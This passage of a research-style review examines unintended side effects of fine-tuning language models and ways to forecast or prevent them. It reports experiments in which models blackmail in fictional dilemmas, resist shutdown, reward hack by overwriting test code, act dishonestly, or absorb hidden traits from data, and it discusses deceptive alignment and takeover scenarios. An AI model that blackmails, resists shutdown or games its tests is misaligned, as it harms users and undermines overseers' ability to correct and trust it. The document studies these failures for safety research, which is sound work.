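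Their other objection is that a deceptive part could not protect itself. During training it would only approve the output of another part that computes what a human would do. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so they expect training to reuse the deceptive part's parameters for something more useful. However, removing a part that always approves doesn't by itself lower the loss, so the pressure to remove it has to come from a preference for simpler networks or from competition for parameters. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive.

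They also discuss a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to believe it is a superintelligence in a story and acts out the plot. They consider this unlikely unless someone starts such a story. They add that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't either. The Terminator experiment casts some doubt on the first point, since fine-tuning on goals alone was enough to make a model adopt a fictional machine's murderous goals. The second point is still a reason to doubt that a takeover would succeed, but a character can do plenty of harm without special knowledge.

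### Forecasting a mimic

A separate argument for trusting imitators is that people can predict them. If two forecasters update by Bayes' rule on the same growing series of observations, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible, their predictions will eventually agree. If one of them is a mimic, a model that generates new items by sampling from its own predictions, the other can forecast the mimic's next output by predicting what the next real item would have been.

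The human forecaster can predict general features of a mimic's output without predicting every detail. For example, a reader who knows she enjoys 30% of fantasy novels should expect to enjoy about 30% of those a good mimic writes, even if she could never write one herself. Similarly, someone who knows that no training text contains a workable plan for seizing power has reason not to expect one from the mimic.

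The agreement may take a very long time to develop, and predictions about dangerous behavior may converge later than predictions about performance. The forecast can also fail if developers later reward the imitator for an effect it only partly controls. For example, if they reward it for writing books that convince readers, it may write only books that argue for obvious claims.

For SFT, the larger problem is again that models are used in situations that differ from their training. A person who had read only the 208 old bird names would have had little reason to expect the model to answer that the United States has 38 states. Knowing the pretraining data might have helped them predict that answer, but it would hardly have helped them predict that a model trained on lists of numbers would favor owls. The argument therefore supports forecasts mainly for situations that resemble the training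 data.

### What would count as evidence of an aim

The fine-tuning experiments show that imitation can lead to behavior nobody demonstrated, including emergent misalignment, but not that it produces a stable aim. A model that calls for human enslavement in one answer has not acted to bring it about, and it may answer the next question normally. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of an insecure-code model's misaligned answers with a little further training on secure code. Gemini's blackmail looks more purposeful, but it occurred in a single contrived scenario, and almost any change to the training responses altered its rate.

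Better evidence would come from tasks in which the same aim requires opposite actions. If a model wants to keep its access to a server, it should send a message when silence would end that access and stay silent when a message would end it. A model with only a habit of sending messages would send one in both cases. Experimenters could also test whether the model gives up an immediate success for a later one, finds another route when they block the first, and pursues the same aim in unrelated tasks. To look for deceptive alignment, they could vary whether the model has reason to believe that its answers will affect its training. They would need to run the same tests on the model before fine-tuning and on a matched control, since an aim could date from pretraining.

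Krueger's own example would be easier to test in small networks trained from scratch. A network would learn to imitate a program that plans five moves ahead, using the program's solutions to thousands of mazes in which every reward lies within five moves. The experimenter would then place a large reward 20 moves away. If the network consistently headed for that reward in new mazes, even when the route required passing up nearer ones, it would have learned to plan without the program's five-move limit. The experimenter could then add demonstrations in which the program ignores distant rewards, and measure how many it takes to correct the mistake and whether the correction still holds when the reward is 40 moves away.

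## Can side effects be predicted from the data and prevented?

Researchers discovered most known side effects of fine-tuning by testing models after training. If developers could predict these effects from the data, they could change the data or the training method before training. Researchers have tried to predict them either by having language models read the data or by taking measurements inside the model before training.

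### Datasets built to surprise

Testing a forecasting method takes many known cases, and the earlier literature offered only dozens. Ye and colleagues therefore built an automated search for datasets that meet three criteria:

1. Training on the dataset makes a model show a particular behavior more often than before.
2. The dataset reads like ordinary fine-tuning data.
3. Someone who reads the dataset would not expect the behavior.

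Language models judged all three. To measure the second, a judge model compared two datasets at a time and picked the one that looked more like real data. To measure the third, three models read each dataset and chose its side effect from a list of eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, acting distressed and speaking as if from the 19th century.

The search used four methods to produce datasets of about 150 prompts and responses, and tested them on a Qwen3 student model with 1.7 billion parameters. In one method, a language model repeatedly made small changes to the descriptions of the most successful datasets, and new datasets were written from the results. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite ordinary responses, rewarding it when the rewrites moved the student toward the behavior. The other two came from research on subliminal learning.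 The four methods yielded 9,119 candidates, of which 6,575 still passed the first criterion when a stronger judge scored the students' answers.

One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The judge rated the dataset as natural as real fine-tuning data, and all three models failed to identify its effect. They all failed on 20% of the collection.

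Ye and colleagues also gave 64 of the datasets to 25 machine learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. In 63% of trials, the other researchers named a behavior that the dataset caused, compared with 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50% for random guessing. Random guessing scored this high because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviors, and any of them counted as correct. Ye and colleagues adopted this rule after the study. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behavior the search had targeted, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57%, and random guessing 12.5%.

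The 86% overstates the model's ability. Of the datasets in the study, 67% made the student more likely to resist shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers did. Most of the model's correct answers beyond the intended behavior were that the student would become more likely to resist shutdown. The 57% is better evidence that its predictions drew on something specific in the data. The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, so their low score doesn't show the best that people can do.

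### What a search can show about ordinary data

The collection shows that natural-looking data can have side effects that experts don't foresee. It doesn't show how often ordinary data have them, because the number of datasets found depends on how long and how well people search. Ye and colleagues suggest that the earlier examples came from a large, little-explored region of possible datasets. That may be true even if developers rarely use a dataset from that region by accident. Measuring the risk would require fine-tuning models on ordinary datasets chosen without regard to their effects.

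Behavior that nobody was searching for comes closest to such evidence. Most of the datasets increased more than one of the eight behaviors, which suggests that a small model's behavior is easy to disturb. But some of these changes may mean little. Ye and colleagues think that resistance to shutdown rose because the model often responded to questions about shutdown with disclaimers or refusals before fine-tuning, and became more likely to answer them afterward.

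Some datasets also entered the collection by chance. The stronger judge scored only stored answers, so it could correct the first judge's mistakes but could not detect an unusual training run. Some datasets failed to reproduce their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. But when they trained five other models on every dataset, 72% of the datasets significantly raised the behavior in all five, so most effects were not flukes. The share was 84% for datasets whose effects the three models had identified and 53% for those all three got wrong, so the effects that are hardest to predict also seem to depend more on the particular student.

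### Forecasting from activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, look for the side effect in the model's response to the data before any training. They run each training example through the original model and record the activations at the last token. The average over all examples, $h^{(l)}$, serves as a summary of the dataset at layer $l$. They then ask the original model test questions while adding this average to its activations $a^{(l)}$:

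$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the simulated training. If the altered model names pandas as its favorite animal more often, the forecast is that fine-tuning will have the same effect. This method could work if fine-tuning mostly shifts activations in a constant direction, as Blank and colleagues found for preferences hidden in numbers.

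The main test used data designed to pass on a preference without mentioning the preferred item. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item.

| Preference | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
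| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

Two of the forecasts are close, one has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the last has the wrong direction. Training on normal data lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have raised it slightly while fine-tuning itself lowered it. The method cannot represent the effect of fine-tuning itself.

The choice of multiplier is a more serious problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the real outcome, a developer could not choose the multiplier this way before training. The forecast is also sensitive to the multiplier. With a summary based on only four examples, the forecast for Reagan was 15.6% at a multiplier of 1, 17.6% at 2 and zero at 3, where the model's output had begun to break down.

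They also tried to forecast how often a model would give unsafe responses to attack-style prompts. The forecast for insecure code was 44.85%, and the actual rate rose from 40.75% to 45.4%. But secure code raised the rate even more, to 47.85%, so this test probably measured a general weakening of refusals more than emergent misalignment.

### A side effect in a released model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports an unforeseen side effect in the previous model, Opus 4.7, which had received training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic discovered that this training had contributed to misaligned behavior, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

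It is unclear whether the training was supervised. Ye and colleagues refer to a business-skills dataset, but Anthropic refers to "training environments", a term developers mostly use for reinforcement learning. The case shows that useful training can have a harmful side effect that its developer overlooks, but it may not be an example of imitation.

Removing the training had a downside. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. At the highest effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the next-highest setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Opus 4.8 did not show the earlier model's misaligned behavior in the simulation, but scammers deceived it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. The two models surely differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this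 comparison how much of either change came from removing the training.

Dropping a whole part of training is a crude way to prevent side effects. Filtering out the worst examples often fails, and early stopping and more varied prompts help with only some of them. Several newer methods keep the training but try to change what the model learns from it.

### Training on reasons

Demonstrations often fit several rules, and including the reasons for a response can indicate which rule is meant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Teaching Claude Why* to models that sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, the blackmail rate was 22% before the training. It fell to 15% with training on good responses without their ethical deliberation, and to 3% when the same responses included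 it.

The content of the dilemmas mattered as well. In another dataset, the model advises users facing dilemmas in which, as Anthropic describes them, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. Three million tokens of this advice improved the model's behavior as much as about 85 million tokens that closely resembled the test. This is a desirable side effect, since training the model to advise other people also made it behave better when it faced dilemmas itself.

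de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the role of reasons on a much simpler behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems whose solutions end with the answer in a box, and then asked it for gift ideas, facts and technical instructions. The examples fit two rules, "box the answer in mathematics" and "always box the answer". The model mostly learned the first and boxed 10.3% of its other answers.

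When every training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the boxing rate rose to 94.5%. It was 97.4% when the boxed answers were excluded from the training loss, so the model hardly needed to be trained on them. The obvious explanation is that the model tends to box its answer after stating that it always does.

But that can't be the whole explanation. In a control run where the added sentence was "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model boxed 62.5% of its answers outside mathematics. Other irrelevant sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%, still twice the rate without an added sentence. De la Fuente and Conmy say they can't explain this. The model may have learned to begin all its answers with the added sentence, which made every answer resemble the mathematical ones from its first words. Checking how often the sentence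 appears in the new answers, and deleting it before the model continues, would test this.

The control result raises the possibility that some of the benefit of deliberation in the blackmail experiment came from features of the text other than its reasons. It also shows that side effects are hard to forecast, since few people would expect a remark about a set of problems to make a model box its gift ideas.

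Training on reasons can also spread bad behavior. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B on responses that argued against shutting the model down. The responses with the most explicit first-person reasons led to the strongest self-preservation in 36 new scenarios. The honest programming solutions that increased reward hacking also came with reasoning about how to pass the tests. Developers who add reasoning to demonstrations therefore have to check it as carefully as the actions.

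### Mixing in the student's own answers

Demonstrations by another model can damage abilities unrelated to the behavior they teach. de la Fuente and Conmy isolated this effect by having different models rewrite the same responses. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, lost more accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, when trained on GPT-4.1's rewrites than when trained on its own. Rewrites by a more capable teacher, Sonnet 5, also lowered its accuracy, while those by the larger Qwen3.6-27B did about as little harm as the student's own. The similarity of the text to the student's usual output seems to matter more than the teacher's ability. But the student's own rewrites taught the intended behavior less strongly.

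Mixing two kinds of data avoids much of this trade-off. De la Fuente and Conmy built on an earlier project that had trained Qwen3-32B on responses by Claude reflecting a philosophy of impermanence, in order to reduce self-interested misbehavior in simulated scenarios involving murder and exfiltration (smuggling out data). The training reduced misbehavior but also lowered the GPQA score. Adding ordinary requests that Qwen3-32B had answered itself restored most of the lost accuracy and kept misbehavior low. Sonnet's answers to the same requests did not restore the accuracy, so the benefit depended on who wrote them.

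The order of training mattered. When the student trained on its own answers only after the other training, accuracy recovered but the improvement in behavior faded. In a separate run with later harmless training, the model had lost 88% of the improvement at its worst point, while a model that had first trained on documents about the intended philosophy lost 39%. These are single runs, so the exact figures may not replicate.

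The results agree with the finding that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting. They provide little evidence about the more alarming side effects, because GPQA would not reveal that a model had become deceptive. The fading can both help and hurt a developer, since later training on ordinary answers may remove an unwanted trait along with a wanted one.

### Inoculation prompting

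If a developer can't remove bad behavior from a dataset, inoculation prompting can lead the model to link the behavior to an instruction in the prompt instead of learning it as a general habit. The developer adds a line to the training prompts requesting the behavior or saying that it is acceptable, then leaves that line out when people use the model.

The log loss shows why this can help. Suppose a model writes insecure code 1% of the time by default and 90% of the time when asked to. An insecure demonstration then has a loss of 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. With the instruction, the model already predicts the response well, so training on it should change the model little. The persona view leads to a similar conclusion, since writing insecure code on request is not evidence of bad character.

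The security-class requests that kept GPT-4o from becoming broadly misaligned worked this way, as did the instruction to rely on mentions of ambiance when rating reviews. But the security-class requests did not help Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers when experimenters put the excusing instruction back into the prompt. A user or a web page might supply similar words by accident. Nobody can write an instruction that excuses a side effect they haven't noticed, so the method would not have helped with the everyday questions that made a model apologize repeatedly.

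### Text that describes a behavior

The methods so far change the demonstrations or their prompts, but developers can also change the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter language models. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data lowered a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned systems raised it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

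Such documents can also change what a model learns from identical demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on texts discussing the principles each was supposed to follow, then gave them all the same fine-tuning. The values the models adopted depended on which principles they had read about.

Training on descriptions of a bad behavior can make a model more likely to engage in it, even if the text contains no examples of the behavior. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about a fictional Claude for *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. The first set says that Claude often reward hacks, meaning that it exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and the second says that it never does. Training on the first set raised reward hacking in a Haiku model from 4.1% to 7.2%, while training on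 the second lowered it to 2.9%. The largest model they tested changed in the same way, but another large model did not hack more after training on the first set. Each set contained between 92 and 150 million tokens on this one subject, so a few articles would probably have much less effect.

More realistic training afterwards removed the worst effects, such as overwriting the code that tests a program, and weakened the rest. However, the documents could still influence what the models learned in later training. Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reward-seeking after SFT and rewarded them for hacking in a simple environment. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents in which Claude hacks reasoned about reward considerably more often than the others.

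Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Behavioral Couplings* that such a hidden influence can be much stronger. They invented three characters with two traits each and wrote 1,000 documents about each character. One character, Ducky, explains science in the playful manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training on the documents, mixed with ordinary web text, Qwen3.5-9B showed neither of Ducky's traits. But after they fine-tuned it on 1,000 demonstrations of only the duck-like explanations, it began urging users to let their friendships fade.

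Across the three characters and two models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of the relevant answers. It never appeared when the same demonstrations were used to train a model that had not been trained on the documents. This comparison is close to the experiment that could settle the case of the old bird names, since the demonstrations stay the same and only the earlier text differs. It is direct evidence that a link learned from descriptions can determine a side effect. It doesn't show that links in ordinary pretraining text, which are weaker and compete with many others, have as strong an effect.

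The link was fairly specific. Fine-tuning on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as a love of eagles instead of owls, brought out the second trait at most 10% of the time. For at least one character, though, the experimenters had built this specificity into the documents. Their instructions for writing them included the rule that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree.

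Links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on duck-like explanations then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of relevant answers, although no document mentioned ducks and whisky together. An auditor who read each document separately would not have found the connection.

Training the model against the second trait before training it on the demonstrations lowered that trait's rate to zero. As with inoculation, this required knowing which trait to target. Prompting is an easy way to look for it. Instructing the model to show the first trait, without any fine-tuning, brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers.

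### What a reliable forecast would require

A forecast has to take the starting model into account, because identical demonstrations in the Ducky experiment had a large side effect in one model and none in another. Ye and colleagues, however, conclude from the transfer of their datasets that side effects are largely a property of the data. Both findings make sense if most models learn similar associations from similar web text. Reading the data may then be enough to predict effects that come from common associations, but not those that depend on a particular model's history.

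A forecaster also has to recognize harmless data. Suppose that 1% of datasets have a serious side effect, and that a forecaster detects 86% of these but also wrongly flags 14% of the others. Among 10,000 datasets, it would correctly flag 86 and wrongly flag 1,386, so only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. The real rates can't be estimated from Ye and colleagues' study, because every dataset in it had a side effect and the participants knew this.

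In practice, a developer wouldn't have a list of eight behaviors either. When a model had to suggest four possible side effects without such a list, at least one suggestion matched the intended behavior for 81% of the datasets. That is promising, but a developer would have to investigate all four suggestions for every dataset.

Instead of forecasting side effects, developers can train the model and then test it. The activation method took 18% to 27% as much computing time as an efficient form of fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B, so it has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. Developers can also do trial runs on a small model. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found with their small model, 82% also affected one eight times as large. It is unknown how many side effects in large models a small one would miss. Tests after training may also become easier. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues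 (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and trained an add-on that makes such a model report whether it has become safer or riskier than its original. The reports generalized to new models and new categories of harm, but they cover only compliance with harmful requests.

A convincing test would use several hundred datasets, chosen at random from those developers actually use. Forecasters would see the data and the starting model, fix settings such as the activation multiplier, and predict how likely each of a wide range of behaviors is to increase and by how much. Experimenters would then fine-tune several copies of the model on each dataset with different random seeds, along with matched controls, and score the forecasts against trial runs on a small model. Some of the starting models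 should already have been trained on documents that link unrelated traits, and the forecasters should not be told which ones. A method that uses only the data would miss side effects caused by those links, while one that examines the model might find them.
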